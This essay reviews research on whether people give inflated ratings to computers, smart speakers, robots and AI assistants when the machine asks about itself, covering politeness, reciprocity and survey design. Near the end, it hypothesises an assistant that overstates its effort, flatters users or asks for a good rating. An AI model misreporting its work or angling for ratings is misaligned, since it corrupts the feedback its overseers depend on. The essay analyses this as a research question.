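A computer can ask a question without an interviewer in the room, which should reduce the wish to look good. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 studies and found that people disclosed more on a computer than by other methods. The difference was larger when the comparison was with face-to-face interviews and when the questions were sensitive, and smaller in more recent studies. A later analysis by Richman, Kiesler and colleagues (1999) found almost no average difference in social desirability between computer and paper questionnaires. People distorted their answers less on the computer if they were alone and could go back over them.

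These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from removing the interviewer, which a paper form also does. However, *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, by Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, summarizes large field surveys in which people reported more sensitive information, such as drug use and numbers of sexual partners, on a computer than to an interviewer or on paper.

A computer that seems more like a person might lose this advantage. Tourangeau and colleagues tested this idea with 3,047 people who completed a web survey around 2001. At several points the survey displayed a photograph of a male researcher, a photograph of a female researcher or only the study's logo. Half the respondents saw impersonal text, while the rest saw a chattier version that used the word "I", thanked them by name and sometimes repeated their earlier answers.

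None of this made people noticeably less frank. Out of seven possible embarrassing admissions, such as having used cocaine or not having voted, people made an average of 3.27 in the impersonal version and 3.30 in the chatty one. The chatty version did not raise their scores on a test of impression management either. The photographs had one of the expected effects, on attitudes to women's roles. On a scale from 8 to 24, where higher scores meant more egalitarian views, the averages were 18.19 with the woman's picture, 18.09 with the logo and 17.77 with the man's. Respondents may have adjusted their answers to suit the person in the picture, or the picture may just have brought one sex to mind.

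With about 500 people in each of its six groups, the study could have detected even fairly small effects. But it used a photograph and a few prepared sentences, which are very different from an assistant that replies to whatever the user writes. Its sensitive questions were also about the respondents themselves, so it did not test whether people would hesitate to criticise the program asking the questions.

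### The same voice with a different label

Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, varied only what people believed about the interviewer. Forty psychology students took part in a mock job interview over loudspeakers. Everyone heard the same ten recorded questions in a man's voice, distorted to pass for either a person or a machine. The researchers told half the students that the interviewer was a person in another room, and the other half that it was an artificially intelligent computer program. At the end, the voice told each student whether they had got the job.

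Students who believed they were talking to a person behaved more sociably. Hidden video showed that they smiled during about 13 per cent of the questions, compared with 8 per cent for students who believed they were talking to a computer. They also spoke up to fill a silence after 47 per cent of the questions, compared with 28 per cent. The effect sizes were roughly *d* = 0.7 for smiling and 0.9 for filling silences, but these estimates are imprecise because each group had 20 students. Many students in the "human" group also doubted that the interviewer was human, which may have reduced the differences.

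Aharoni and Fridlund interpret the smiles as attempts to engage or appease the interviewer, not as signs of happiness, because the students who smiled more did not report feeling happier. This supports the idea that a computer exerts less social pressure than a person. But the study did not measure how honestly the students described themselves, so it can't show that less pressure made them franker.

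The students also rated the interviewer on a form that the experimenter handed them afterwards. The label made no clear difference to these ratings, but the study was too small to rule one out. The outcome of the interview mattered more, as students who got the job found the interviewer more likeable and more expert, whether they believed it was a person or a computer. Among those who thought they had spoken to a computer, average likeability was 4.0 out of 7 after an acceptance and 2.2 after a rejection. Politeness is an unlikely explanation because the interviewer did not ask for the ratings. The good news may have changed what the students actually thought of the interviewer.

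### Frankness about oneself and about the asker

Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to, which implies that people should be kinder to computers than the work on disclosure suggests. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) reported in *Are People Polite to Computers?* that people rated a computer more favourably when it asked about its own performance.

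This is compatible with the finding that people disclose more to a computer, because people can be franker about themselves without being franker about the computer. A frank answer to a computer's question about drinking may embarrass the respondent but does not criticise the computer, so *s* matters and *p* is close to zero. A frank answer to a question about how good the computer's advice was reveals little about the respondent but may criticise the computer, so *p* matters and *s* is small.

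The two predictions also come from different comparisons. Research on disclosure usually compares a computer with a human interviewer, while research on politeness compares a computer that asks about itself with a form or another computer. Both predictions can be right. Suppose, for example, that Ana has ten drinks a week and gets advice on cutting down that she thinks deserves a 3 out of 5.

| Who gives the advice | Who asks the questions | Drinks she admits to | Rating she gives the advice |
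|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse | The same nurse | 6 | 4.0 |
| An assistant | The same assistant | 9 | 3.5 |
| An assistant | An anonymous form | 9 | 3.0 |

Ana is franker with the assistant than with the nurse, both about her drinking and about the advice. But she still rates the assistant more generously when it asks for the rating than when she fills in a form. A company that saw how openly users discussed their drinking with its assistant could easily conclude that they would be equally open about the quality of its advice, but in this example the rating would be off by half a point.

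Users may also be less frank about themselves with a current assistant than with the computers in the older studies. Many are logged in, and some know that the company stores their conversations and that its staff may read them. This could increase *s* without affecting *p*. To measure *p*, a researcher has to give people the same help from the same machine and vary only who asks for the rating.

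## Experiments in which a machine asks about its own performance

The prediction that people will flatter a machine that asks about itself rests on two premises. People soften a judgement when they give it directly to the one they are judging, and they treat machines as social actors. If both premises hold, users will give a machine higher ratings when it asks for them itself than they would give it on a form or through a different machine.

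Studies of patients and interviewers support the first premise for people, although the effect varied widely between clinics. The researchers who applied the idea to computers relied on a narrower rule of conversation. If a teacher says that a lesson went well and then asks for a pupil's opinion, it is polite for the pupil to agree, but the pupil can be candid if someone else asks.

Researchers call the second premise the "computers are social actors" thesis. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass defended it in *The Media Equation* (1996), a book that drew on 35 studies. They claimed that everyone automatically applies social rules to machines, without believing that the machines have feelings. They argued that for most of human history anything that talked and responded was a person, so the brain had no reason to evolve separate reactions to talking objects. Nass later suggested that certain features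 trigger these social reactions, including language, a voice, a face, displays of emotion, replies that depend on what the user said earlier, and a role that people usually fill, such as teaching. Even a text-only AI assistant has several of these features.

The conclusion needs more than these two premises, though. People may respond socially to a machine in some ways and not in others. For example, they may thank it for an answer and still rate the answer harshly. And if users are being polite to the company rather than the machine, they will be just as polite on a form that they expect the company to read. The ratings given to the machine and those on the form will then both be too high, and comparing them will not reveal the bias.

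When asked, users deny that they were being polite. Defenders of the thesis expect this because they hold that the reactions are automatic, so the denials can't show whether the thesis is true. The only useful evidence is therefore differences in the ratings themselves.

### Desktop computers in the 1990s

Nass, Moon and Carney ran two experiments with 30 people each, one with a computer that used text and one with a computer that spoke. The computer taught each participant some facts about American culture, gave a test, commented on the participant's performance and praised its own. Participants then rated the computer on 21 scales from 1 to 10. A third gave their ratings on the same computer, a third on an identical computer across the room, and a third on paper.

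In both experiments, people who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings than either of the other groups, with standardised effects ranging from 1.07 to 2.06. The same-computer ratings were also more uniform, which the researchers took as a sign that people were being polite and not judging each quality separately. But ratings near the top of a scale have less room to vary, so the uniformity may follow from the high scores.

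The design rules out several other explanations. Everyone had the same lesson and heard the same self-praise, so the quality of the help can't explain the gap. Participants had as much reason to spare the programmer's feelings when they answered on the second, identical computer across the room, so that motive can't explain it either.

The design does not separate politeness from demand characteristics. A computer's praise of its own teaching strongly hints that a favorable rating is expected, and this hint may influence participants more when the same computer asks for the rating. In the notation used earlier, the gap could come from *φ* × E[*h*], *p*, or both.

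The effects are also surprisingly large. With a *d* of 2.06, a typical person in the same-computer group gave a higher rating than about 98 per cent of the comparison group. The gap between clinic and home interviews in Madagascar, where patients were judging the staff who had just treated them, was only about 0.43. It seems unlikely that people are several times as polite to a desktop computer as to a nurse. With ten people in each group, the true effect could have been far smaller than the estimate. A rough 95 per cent interval around the smallest of the estimates runs from 0.1 to 2.0.

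FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replication attempts, lists one replication of this work, by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), and records it as failed. The atlas took that verdict from the abstract. It leaves out several other experiments that tried the same comparison with different machines and had more mixed results.

### Agents, websites, phones and robots

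In an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, 63 people talked to Max, a life-sized animated man, and then rated him on four scales. They answered questions from Max, filled in a questionnaire in the same room, or filled one in outside it. The only statistically significant difference was that people rated Max's competence higher when he asked the questions than when they filled in the questionnaire in the same room (*d* = 0.66).

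That is weak evidence of politeness. The study compared Max with two questionnaires on four scales, making eight comparisons. If these were independent and Max's questions had no effect, chance would still produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. Politeness should also have affected friendliness at least as much as competence, and the gap should have been widest when people answered outside the room, away from Max.

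Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula tested the effects of the computer and the website separately. They found no significant effect of the computer among 72 participants, which contradicts the result from the 1990s. There was a difference between websites (*d* = 0.49), though the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.96. Perhaps people no longer think they are dealing with the computer itself. If so, an assistant's users would be polite to it on any device, and switching devices would not make them franker.

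Carolus and colleagues repeated the tutoring experiment with smartphones. A phone taught 108 people in Würzburg 20 facts about Canada, then gave them a 12-question test. Whatever they answered, it told them that they had got 8 questions right and that it had prepared them well. They then rated its teaching on that phone, on another phone of the same model, or on their own phone.

The comparison between the two identical phones is the closest to the original, and it showed no significant difference. A later review gives the difference as *d* = 0.015, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.62. These figures are inconsistent, because the estimate should lie in the middle of the interval, at about 0.15. The significance test in the original report (*p* = 0.82, corrected for multiple comparisons) also implies a difference of about 0.15, so the review's figure probably has a misplaced digit.

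People who used their own phones gave lower ratings than people who used the phone that had taught them, about 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.9 (*d* = 0.57). The researchers suggest that people are franker with their own phone, or that they side with it against a stranger's. Among the 36 people who used their own phones, those who felt close to their phone gave an average of 5.6, while those who did not gave 7.4. But the researchers divided them into these two groups afterwards, and people who are attached to their phones may differ in other ways.

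This result is hard to apply to an AI assistant. People usually talk to an assistant and rate it on their own phone, so the contrast between a borrowed phone and a familiar one doesn't arise. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002) had earlier failed to reproduce Reeves and Nass's results on another small device, the handheld organiser.

A robot has a body and can gesture, so people should be more likely to be polite to it. In the experiment by Leichtmann and Nitsch, 107 students at a German military university each spent about a minute and a half talking with Pepper, a humanoid robot, about topics such as pets and favourite colours. One of three devices (Pepper, a smaller humanoid robot or a tablet) then read out questions about how likeable Pepper was and how good the conversation had been. Everyone answered aloud, so a difference between speech and typing could not affect the comparison.

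None of the differences was significant. Students rated Pepper's likeability at 3.05 out of 5 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. The gap between the ratings the two robots collected has a *d* of 0.41, large enough to matter if it is real. But politeness is a doubtful explanation, because students should have been frankest with the tablet, the least human-like of the three devices, and they gave Pepper its highest average ratings on both measures when the tablet asked.

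The experiment may also have given the students little reason to be polite. They rated the conversation above 4 out of 5 no matter who asked, so few of them seem to have had any criticism to hold back. The questions also called Pepper "robot 1", even when Pepper read them out. A question such as "How much do you like me?" might have encouraged more politeness.

| Machine | Who or what asked instead | People per group | What people rated | *d* | 95% interval |
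|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer (two experiments) | Identical computer, or paper | 10 | The computer's performance | 1.07 to 2.06 | 0.1 to 2.0 for the smallest, 1.0 to 3.1 for the largest |
| Virtual agent | Questionnaire in the same room | about 21 | Competence | 0.66 | 0.0 to 1.3 |
| Website | Another website | 36 | Overall evaluation | 0.49 | 0.02 to 0.96 |
| Smartphone | Identical phone | 36 | Teaching | about 0.15 | −0.31 to 0.62 |
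| Smartphone | Participant's own phone | 36 | Teaching | 0.57 | 0.10 to 1.04 |
| Robot | Another robot | 36 | Likeability | 0.41 | −0.07 to 0.88 |
| Robot | Another robot | 36 | Conversation | 0.07 | −0.40 to 0.54 |
| Robot | Tablet | 36 and 35 | Likeability | −0.06 | −0.54 to 0.41 |
| Robot | Tablet | 36 and 35 | Conversation | −0.38 | −0.86 to 0.10 |

A positive *d* means people gave higher ratings when the machine itself asked. The intervals for the desktop computer and the virtual agent are approximations based on the group sizes.

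If human-like features caused the inflation, adding more of them should increase it. The web survey with photographs and chatty text described earlier was one of three studies by Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, each with more than 1,000 people. Across all three, making the interface more human-like produced only one significant effect, which was very small. These studies are much stronger statistically than the ones in the table, but they measured how people presented themselves, not how they judged the program.

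### A smart speaker that asks "How polite was I?"

The clearest recent result in favour of the thesis comes from *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022), a doctoral dissertation with four experiments on smart speakers. In the first, an Amazon Echo told students that it was gathering advice for newcomers to the university and asked them 25 questions about student life. The students were then randomly assigned to hear it thank them warmly, apologise because it might have misunderstood some answers, or blame them for speaking unclearly or not making sense.

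The Echo then asked students 12 questions about itself, such as "How polite was I?", and they answered aloud with a number from 1 to 7. Afterwards they moved to a desktop computer and filled in a questionnaire that ended with the same 12 questions. The analysis covers 100 students and excludes another 31 whose conversations had technical problems.

| Average rating out of 7 | To the Echo | At the computer |
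|---|---|---|
| Friendliness, after thanks | 5.35 | 4.96 |
| Friendliness, after an apology | 4.86 | 4.54 |
| Friendliness, after blame | 4.51 | 3.94 |
| Competence, after thanks | 5.32 | 4.99 |
| Competence, after an apology | 4.88 | 5.16 |
| Competence, after blame | 4.72 | 4.69 |

Students rated the Echo's friendliness about 0.43 points higher when answering the Echo than when answering at the computer (*d* roughly 0.46, interval about 0.3 to 0.6). The gap was about 0.23 points for the 12 items together (*d* = 0.28) and almost zero for competence. If the result is real, an assistant that asks whether it was pleasant will get more inflated answers than one that asks whether it was right.

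Every student answered the Echo first and the computer second, so ratings may have dropped because the novelty had worn off, or because the questionnaire had made students think about the device's performance and their own. Schneider put the two ratings far apart so that students would not remember their first numbers, but this also gave their opinions more time to change.

The students also spoke their first answers and typed or clicked their second. People may give a kinder number when they say it aloud, whoever is asking, and they can't see the whole scale. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap came from the Echo asking about itself. A better test would have started half the students at the computer and used a second speaker to ask some of them the same questions aloud.

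Competence ratings did not rise along with friendliness ratings, as they would have if the order or the use of speech had raised all the first ratings equally. This is some evidence against the simplest version of these objections, although the effect of novelty could have faded for friendliness alone.

The later experiments had the same weakness but did not repeat the result. In the second, 120 people solved puzzles with an Echo and then rated its performance, first to the Echo and afterwards at a computer. On average the two sets of ratings did not differ. For some participants, Schneider had programmed the Echo to make mistakes that spoiled the game. These mistakes lowered its rating by 1.13 points when the Echo asked and by 0.86 points at the computer. If people had been holding back criticism out of politeness, the mistakes should have lowered the rating less when the Echo asked.

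The fourth experiment, which mainly concerned reciprocity, used the same 12 questions as the first. Its 66 participants rated the speaker's competence lower when the speaker asked (5.53) than when they answered at the computer (5.81). The overall ratings and the ratings of friendliness did not differ significantly. Schneider's abstract says that people rated the speaker better when it asked them directly, but does not mention that two later tests failed to find this.

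The first experiment offers separate evidence that people respond to how a machine treats them. Students the Echo had blamed rated its performance 1.19 points lower than students it had thanked, although it had worked the same way for both. This may be a social reaction, as Schneider believes, or a reasonable response to a device that wasted the user's time by rejecting 25 answers. Under either explanation, the result doesn't show that users who think poorly of the device will hide this when the device asks.

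### What these samples could detect

Small groups can miss a real effect, and they exaggerate the effects they do find. Both problems follow from a short calculation.

Suppose a researcher compares two groups of *n* people. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*), which is roughly how far chance alone tends to move it. By the usual test, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing that test, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in all. So *d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), and

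*n* per group = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

With ten people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only an effect (*d*) of about 1.25 or more. The threshold falls to 0.86 with 21 per group and to 0.66 with 36, the group size in the smartphone and robot experiments. Detecting an effect of 0.2, close to the average effect of explicit demand cues, takes about 390 people per group. Schneider's first experiment was more sensitive than its size suggests, because each student gave both ratings and served as their own comparison. It could reliably detect an effect of about 0.25 on friendliness.

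If the true effect had been 0.2, each comparison in the experiments of the 1990s would have had about a 7 per cent chance of a significant result, and only an estimate of 0.94 or more would have been significant. Any significant estimate they published would therefore have been at least four times too large. This is a good reason to distrust the size of the original effects.

It is a weaker reason to dismiss them altogether. If the true effect had been only 0.2, the chance that two experiments in a row would both succeed was well under 1 per cent. Luck could explain the results only if something else contributed, such as failed studies that nobody published or researchers who tried several analyses and reported the best. The other possibility is that people in the 1990s reacted strongly to a computer that taught them and then asked how it had done, and that the reaction has weakened as such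 machines became ordinary. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right, because each later one also changed the device, the task and the participants.

The later failures to find an effect call for the same caution. With 36 people per group, an experiment has only about a 14 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. The robot experiment's researchers planned it to detect a medium to large effect. They calculated afterwards that they would have needed 222 people, rather than the 107 they had, to detect an effect of the size usual in social psychology.

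The smartphone and robot experiments each compared a machine with another of its kind. Averaging the phone's 0.15 with the robot's 0.41 for likeability gives 0.28, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.61. Using the robot's rating for the conversation instead gives 0.11, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.44. By the earlier conversion, effects of these sizes would raise a 70 per cent share of thumbs-up ratings to about 79 or 74 per cent, respectively. Both intervals include zero but exclude effects as large as those found in the 1990s.

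### Language models and blunt users

No published experiment appears to have made the same comparison with a current language model, with some users rating it in the chat and others rating the same help elsewhere. The machines in these studies all followed a script, except for the robot, whose lines were chosen by a hidden human operator. A language model can hold a much longer and more responsive conversation, which should strengthen the second premise. But its users are more used to talking to machines, and many know that a company collects the ratings, which may weaken it.

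Users' tone is one indirect sign of whether they treat an assistant as a social partner. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude in April and May 2026. A language model classed the user's tone as blunt in 81.5 per cent of the conversations, neutral in 11.6 per cent and polite in 5.6 per cent. In the rest, users were rude or excessively deferential.

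"Blunt" here means short commands or bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgement of what the assistant produced. Polite users said please or thank you, hedged their requests or showed appreciation. The border between blunt and neutral is not obvious, and the researchers could not check the labels against the Claude conversations because Anthropic gave them only grouped results to protect users' privacy. They had refined the model's labelling instructions on ten conversations from a public collection until its labels matched their own.

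These figures fit poorly with the claim that people automatically apply to machines all the social rules they follow with each other, because somebody who asks a colleague to rewrite a letter usually softens the request. But the study did not compare these requests with requests to people, and people who exchange dozens of work messages in an afternoon can be curt with each other too.

The figures are much weaker evidence about ratings, because Shao and colleagues had none from users and making a request differs from giving a rating. In Brown and Levinson's terms, a request threatens the listener's wish to act without interference, while criticism threatens the wish for approval. Users may see no point in apologising for taking up a program's time and still feel awkward giving it 2 out of 5 when it asks how it did. The reverse is also possible, since "please" and "thank you" may be typing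 habits that don't affect scores.

Ratings could also be inflated even if most users are blunt, provided that polite users are much more likely to respond. Suppose, hypothetically, that 6 per cent of users are polite and half of them respond to a request for a rating, while only 5 per cent of the others do. Out of 1,000 users, 30 polite ones and 47 others would respond, so polite users would supply nearly 40 per cent of the ratings.

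## Reciprocity and the good rating as a returned favour

Even a user who doesn't mind offending an assistant may rate it generously out of reciprocity, to repay it for its help.

Reciprocity distorts a rating when the user rates above her real opinion because she feels she owes the helper something. This sense of debt distinguishes reciprocity from politeness and satisfaction. A guest can politely praise a stranger's cake without owing the stranger anything, and a customer who has paid for a haircut can give it five stars because it was good.

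Reciprocity and politeness also work differently when the asker wants criticism. In the earlier model of Ana's rating, feeling indebted would increase *φ*, her wish to please. This raises her rating if she thinks the assistant wants a high score. But if the assistant has convinced her that criticism would help it most, she returns the favour by criticising, and her rating falls. Politeness would still raise her rating.

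### From help to repayment

A rating returns a favour only if the user receives help, feels that she owes something for it, gets an easy chance to return it, and takes that chance. A subscriber, for example, may feel that her monthly fee already covers the help, and other users may find it absurd to owe a program anything. Someone who has typed "thank you" may feel that this was enough.

Whether people feel indebted depends partly on why they think the helper helped. In *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness* (2024), Gao, Jolly and colleagues told 108 participants that they would receive 20 seconds of electric shocks and that strangers could spend money to shorten them. Some strangers supposedly knew that the participant could repay them, while others supposedly thought repayment was impossible. In fact, a computer had set the amounts in advance.

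When the stranger knew repayment was possible, participants thought the stranger expected more in return and cared less about them. Help that seemed strategic made participants feel obligated, while help that seemed caring made them feel grateful, but also guilty at having been a burden. All these feelings can lead people to repay, so we can't tell from a high rating alone which of them a user felt.

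Gratitude is a pleasant feeling of appreciation, while indebtedness is a feeling of having to repay and is usually unpleasant. Chan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness*, asked 759 American students to recall or imagine favours. A helper's selfish motive made the students less grateful but hardly changed how indebted they felt. The more they thought the helper expected something back, the less grateful (*r* = −0.28) and the more indebted (*r* = 0.17) they were. These correlations are weak and concern feelings about favours between people. A well-known experiment found that grateful people return more favours, but a later study failed to replicate it, so the evidence is mixed.

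### Doing extra work for a helpful computer

The first experiment on reciprocity towards computers measured how much work people did for a computer, not how they rated it. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) gave 76 people a task in which a computer appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. Participants could then compare colours on the screen, for as long as they liked, to help a computer build a colour palette suited to human vision. Half did this on the same computer and half on a second, identical one.

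Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed with the same computer made an average of 11.0 comparisons, while those who moved to the other computer made 5.9. Those who stayed also spent more time on the task (104 seconds compared with 60) and made fewer mistakes. Including a second computer strengthens the design, because a good mood after a successful search should have made people equally generous to either machine.

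People who had received mediocre results made more mistakes if they stayed with the same computer than if they switched to another. Fogg and Nass called this retaliation. The result also rules out the explanation that people work better on a machine they already know.

The printed statistics are hard to believe, though. With 19 people per group, the reported *t* of 14.60 for the number of comparisons implies a *d* of about 4.7, more than twice the largest effect in the politeness experiments. The table may mistakenly contain squared values, since some of its results are marked as less significant than a *t* of that size would be. In that case *d* would be about 1.2, which is still very large. People may also have thought that a computer that searched well would make better use of their colour judgements, which would be a reason to help it even if they didn't feel indebted to it.

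Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) repeated parts of the experiment in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* and did not find the effect. Their computer helped students rank items for surviving in a desert. In the helpful version, it appeared to search a database for 22 seconds, supplied relevant facts and gave the student 47 points out of 50. In the unhelpful version, it searched for 2 seconds, supplied irrelevant facts and gave 13 points. Students did not go on to complete significantly more colour rankings for the helpful computer than for the unhelpful one.

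This is a weak refutation. The researchers excluded seven of their 61 students for doing far more rankings than everyone else, and if those students were returning a favour to the computer, the exclusion removed part of the effect. With 24 and 30 students left in the two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only a *d* of about 0.77 or more, and it did not include a second computer.

### Extra work without extra stars

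Schneider's fourth smart-speaker experiment measured both work and ratings. An Amazon Echo taught 66 participants 20 obscure science facts to prepare them for a quiz. Half got a helpful version, in which the ten quiz questions were about those facts. The others got an unhelpful version, with questions on related subjects that the facts did not answer. Regardless of their answers, the Echo told the first group that they had got eight questions right and the second group that they had got two right.

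The Echo then asked for help with its database. Participants could rate up to 15 more facts for how interesting they were, and could stop after any fact. Those it had prepared well rated 7.3 facts on average and the others 4.9 (*d* roughly 0.55, interval about 0.1 to 1.0). As Schneider acknowledges, the difference may come from frustration instead of gratitude, because people who had just heard they failed a quiz may have wanted to leave. A second speaker, like the second computer Fogg and Nass used, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

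The ratings show no sign that participants were repaying the Echo for its help. Those whom it had prepared well rated its competence about the same whether they answered the Echo or a separate computer. If they had wanted to reward it, they should have rated it higher when it asked. Participants who had been poorly prepared by the Echo rated its competence at 5.24 out of 7 when they answered the Echo and 5.75 when they answered the computer. Schneider suggests that these participants were retaliating, though their annoyance may have faded before they reached the computer.

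However, all participants rated the Echo after the optional task, so those who had just judged seven facts as a favour may have felt they no longer owed it anything. An assistant that asks for a rating straight after helping gives users no chance to reciprocate in another way first.

### Chocolate and teaching evaluations

Small gifts can raise the ratings people receive. Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee studied university courses in which one professor lectured and the same teaching assistant taught two discussion sections. They handed out small chocolate bars on the day students evaluated the professor, and the evaluations improved, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Chocolates sweeten up student assessments* (2007). Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues also found that chocolate cookies affected evaluations in a randomised trial during an emergency medicine course (*Availability of cookies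 during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, 2018).

Reciprocity may not explain the chocolate study's result. CSU Northridge's announcement of the study, *Offer of Chocolate Changes the Way Students See a Professor, Study Finds*, described the chocolate as coming from a stranger, so students owed the professor nothing for it unless they assumed the professor had arranged it. The chocolate may instead have put them in a better mood, which can raise a rating without any sense of debt.

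The gifts in these studies had nothing to do with the teaching, so any increase in ratings they caused was an error. With an AI assistant, the favour is the help itself, and users who received better help should give better ratings even if they feel no debt. A company therefore can't detect reciprocity by checking whether ratings rise with the quality of the help.

### Guests and hosts who review each other

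On Airbnb, guests and hosts review each other, so the favour can itself be a good review. Until 2014 the site published each review as soon as someone submitted it, so whoever wrote second could reward or punish the first reviewer. *Tit for Tat* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) describes an experiment in which Airbnb hid reviews from some guests and hosts until both had written one or a fixed time had passed.

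Hiding the reviews lowered guests' average rating by 0.25 per cent, or about a hundredth of a star. But guests wrote negative comments 12 per cent more often and hosts 17 per cent more often, while the rate of one-star ratings from guests fell by 31 per cent. Returned favours had been raising ratings and retaliation had been lowering them, so much of the change doesn't show in the average. More people also wrote reviews when the reviews were hidden, partly out of curiosity about what the other side had written, so some of the difference may come from a change in who wrote them.

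AI assistants don't normally publish reviews of their users, so the two sides have no ratings to trade, although an assistant can flatter a user before asking for one. A user can still retaliate against an assistant that wasted their time by giving it a lower rating than its help deserved when it asks for a rating.

Airbnb also offered a $25 coupon for leaving a review to half of a group of guests who had gone many days without reviewing their stay. The coupon increased the rate of reviews by 70 per cent and lowered the rate of five-star reviews by eight percentage points. Guests owed the host nothing for the coupon because it came from Airbnb, and it drew in people whose stays had been less good. A company that rewards users for answering could therefore see its average rating fall even if the reward makes each user rate a little more generously.

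### What the assistant says it did and needs

Suppose the assistant writes Ana an excellent cancellation letter, including the notice period, and then asks for a thumbs-up. She is grateful and presses the button. She would also have approved of the letter on an anonymous form, so her gratitude has not distorted the rating. It may still contribute to selection bias by making her more likely to answer than a disappointed user.

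Suppose the letter is the mediocre one, and the assistant adds that it compared dozens of gym contracts and rewrote the text four times. Between people, effort can increase a debt, and Chan and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that indebtedness depends on how much the helper gave up. Spending ten more seconds on a letter is no sacrifice for a program, but Ana may respond as though it were. She may also conclude that so much work must have produced a good letter, which would be opinion change. The account of the work is useful to her only if she learns something about the letter from it, such as which of the gym's rules the assistant checked. The experiment by Gerritsen and colleagues can't isolate the effect of apparent effort, because the computer that searched for longer also gave better information.

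An assistant can also tell Ana that a good rating would help it. This gives her a way to repay its help, and direct requests for a favour did shift people's choices in economics experiments. But the request may make the earlier help look like a strategy for getting a good score. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, people who thought a helper had repayment in mind felt more obliged but less cared for. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people were more willing to return a favour when the helper seemed to expect less in return. A blunt request might therefore lower some ratings or lead users not to answer.

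In *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (2025), an AI agent asked participants for opinions that would help it develop a messaging app. People can agree to such a request out of kindness or curiosity rather than to repay a favour, and users can give an assistant an extra star for the same reasons.

### When gratitude belongs in the rating

Whether gratitude biases a rating depends on what the rating is meant to measure. If a company wants to know how users feel after a chat, gratitude is part of a correct answer. If it wants to know how useful the letter was, Ana's gratitude for the hour she saved needs no correction, because saving her time is part of how the letter was useful. But her gratitude for the assistant's apparent kindness or hard work is weak evidence of the letter's usefulness, and an extra star she gives to return a favour is no evidence of it.

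A useful test is whether the same help would get the same score if the rating could not benefit the helper. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) describes something close to this test in a large online labour market, where employers rated freelancers publicly and, for ten months, also privately. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4 per cent publicly gave that worker at least four stars out of five. Employers almost never gave good private feedback and bad public feedback.

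The site then began to show future employers averages of the private scores. These scores started rising immediately, while the tone of employers' written comments hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers had become less candid because a bad score could now harm the worker and the worker might complain.

Employers who had paid for poor work owed the freelancer nothing, so this was not reciprocity. The test detects any wish to help or spare the person being rated, whether or not it comes from a debt. To isolate repayment, a researcher could also ask people whom the assistant had not helped to rate the same letter. The same assistant would have to ask everyone, so that politeness stays constant. With invented ratings out of 5, the results might look like this:

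| Who rates the mediocre letter | Rating cannot benefit the assistant | Rating can benefit the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users who needed the letter | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| People who had no use for it | 3.0 | 3.2 |

People who had no use for the letter add 0.2 points out of general kindness. The users it was written for add 0.5, so repayment accounts for

(3.5 − 3.0) − (3.2 − 3.0) = 0.3 points.

This assumes both groups are equally kind. The test also depends on what participants believe, because someone who suspects the company will use the rating anyway may still try to repay the assistant. And it would miss users who give five stars purely as a thank-you, since they would do so even if the rating benefited nobody.

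## What changes when the assistant conducts the survey

A printed questionnaire asks everyone the same questions and cannot respond to the answers. An assistant that runs the survey can word the questions, react to the answers, choose which ones to follow up on, and turn the user's words into a score. Any of these can raise the recorded rating even if the user's opinion of the help stays the same.

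Recent experiments have compared AI interviewers with forms and with human interviewers, mostly on political questions. Anthropic Interviewer is the most informative case for interviews about AI itself, because Anthropic has described its method and some participants have published their transcripts.

### Anthropic Interviewer

In a study with Anthropic Interviewer, researchers set the goals and Claude drafts the questions, which the researchers then revise. Claude interviews the participants and chooses follow-up questions as it goes. Afterwards it looks for themes and illustrative quotations, and according to Anthropic the researchers help check and interpret the results.

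Anthropic (2025) first tried the tool on 1,250 professionals from crowdworking sites: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. They talked to Claude for 10 to 15 minutes about AI at work. The same month, Anthropic invited Claude's users to a similar interview about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the results from 80,508 people in 159 countries.

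These users knew that an AI from Anthropic was interviewing them. Anthropic told them beforehand that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. In its first message, the interviewer introduced itself as "an AI interviewer from Anthropic" and joked about an AI asking about AI. An app developer who took part reproduced this message in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, and another participant's transcript, *Interview with Claude* (2025), opens with the same words.

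According to Anthropic, the interviewer could draw on earlier conversations with users who had switched on Claude's memory feature. Under the terms for interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may combine answers with summaries of how participants use Claude and compare one person's answers across several studies. This gives users who read the terms one more reason to try to look good.

Anthropic lists demand characteristics among the limits of its first test. Participants knew that an AI was interviewing them about their use of AI, which may have changed what they said and how willing they were to engage. Anthropic does not mention two other possible cues. The interviewer belonged to a company that sells AI, and Claude planned the interviews from instructions that included the company's hypotheses about each group, so its questions could have hinted at those hypotheses.

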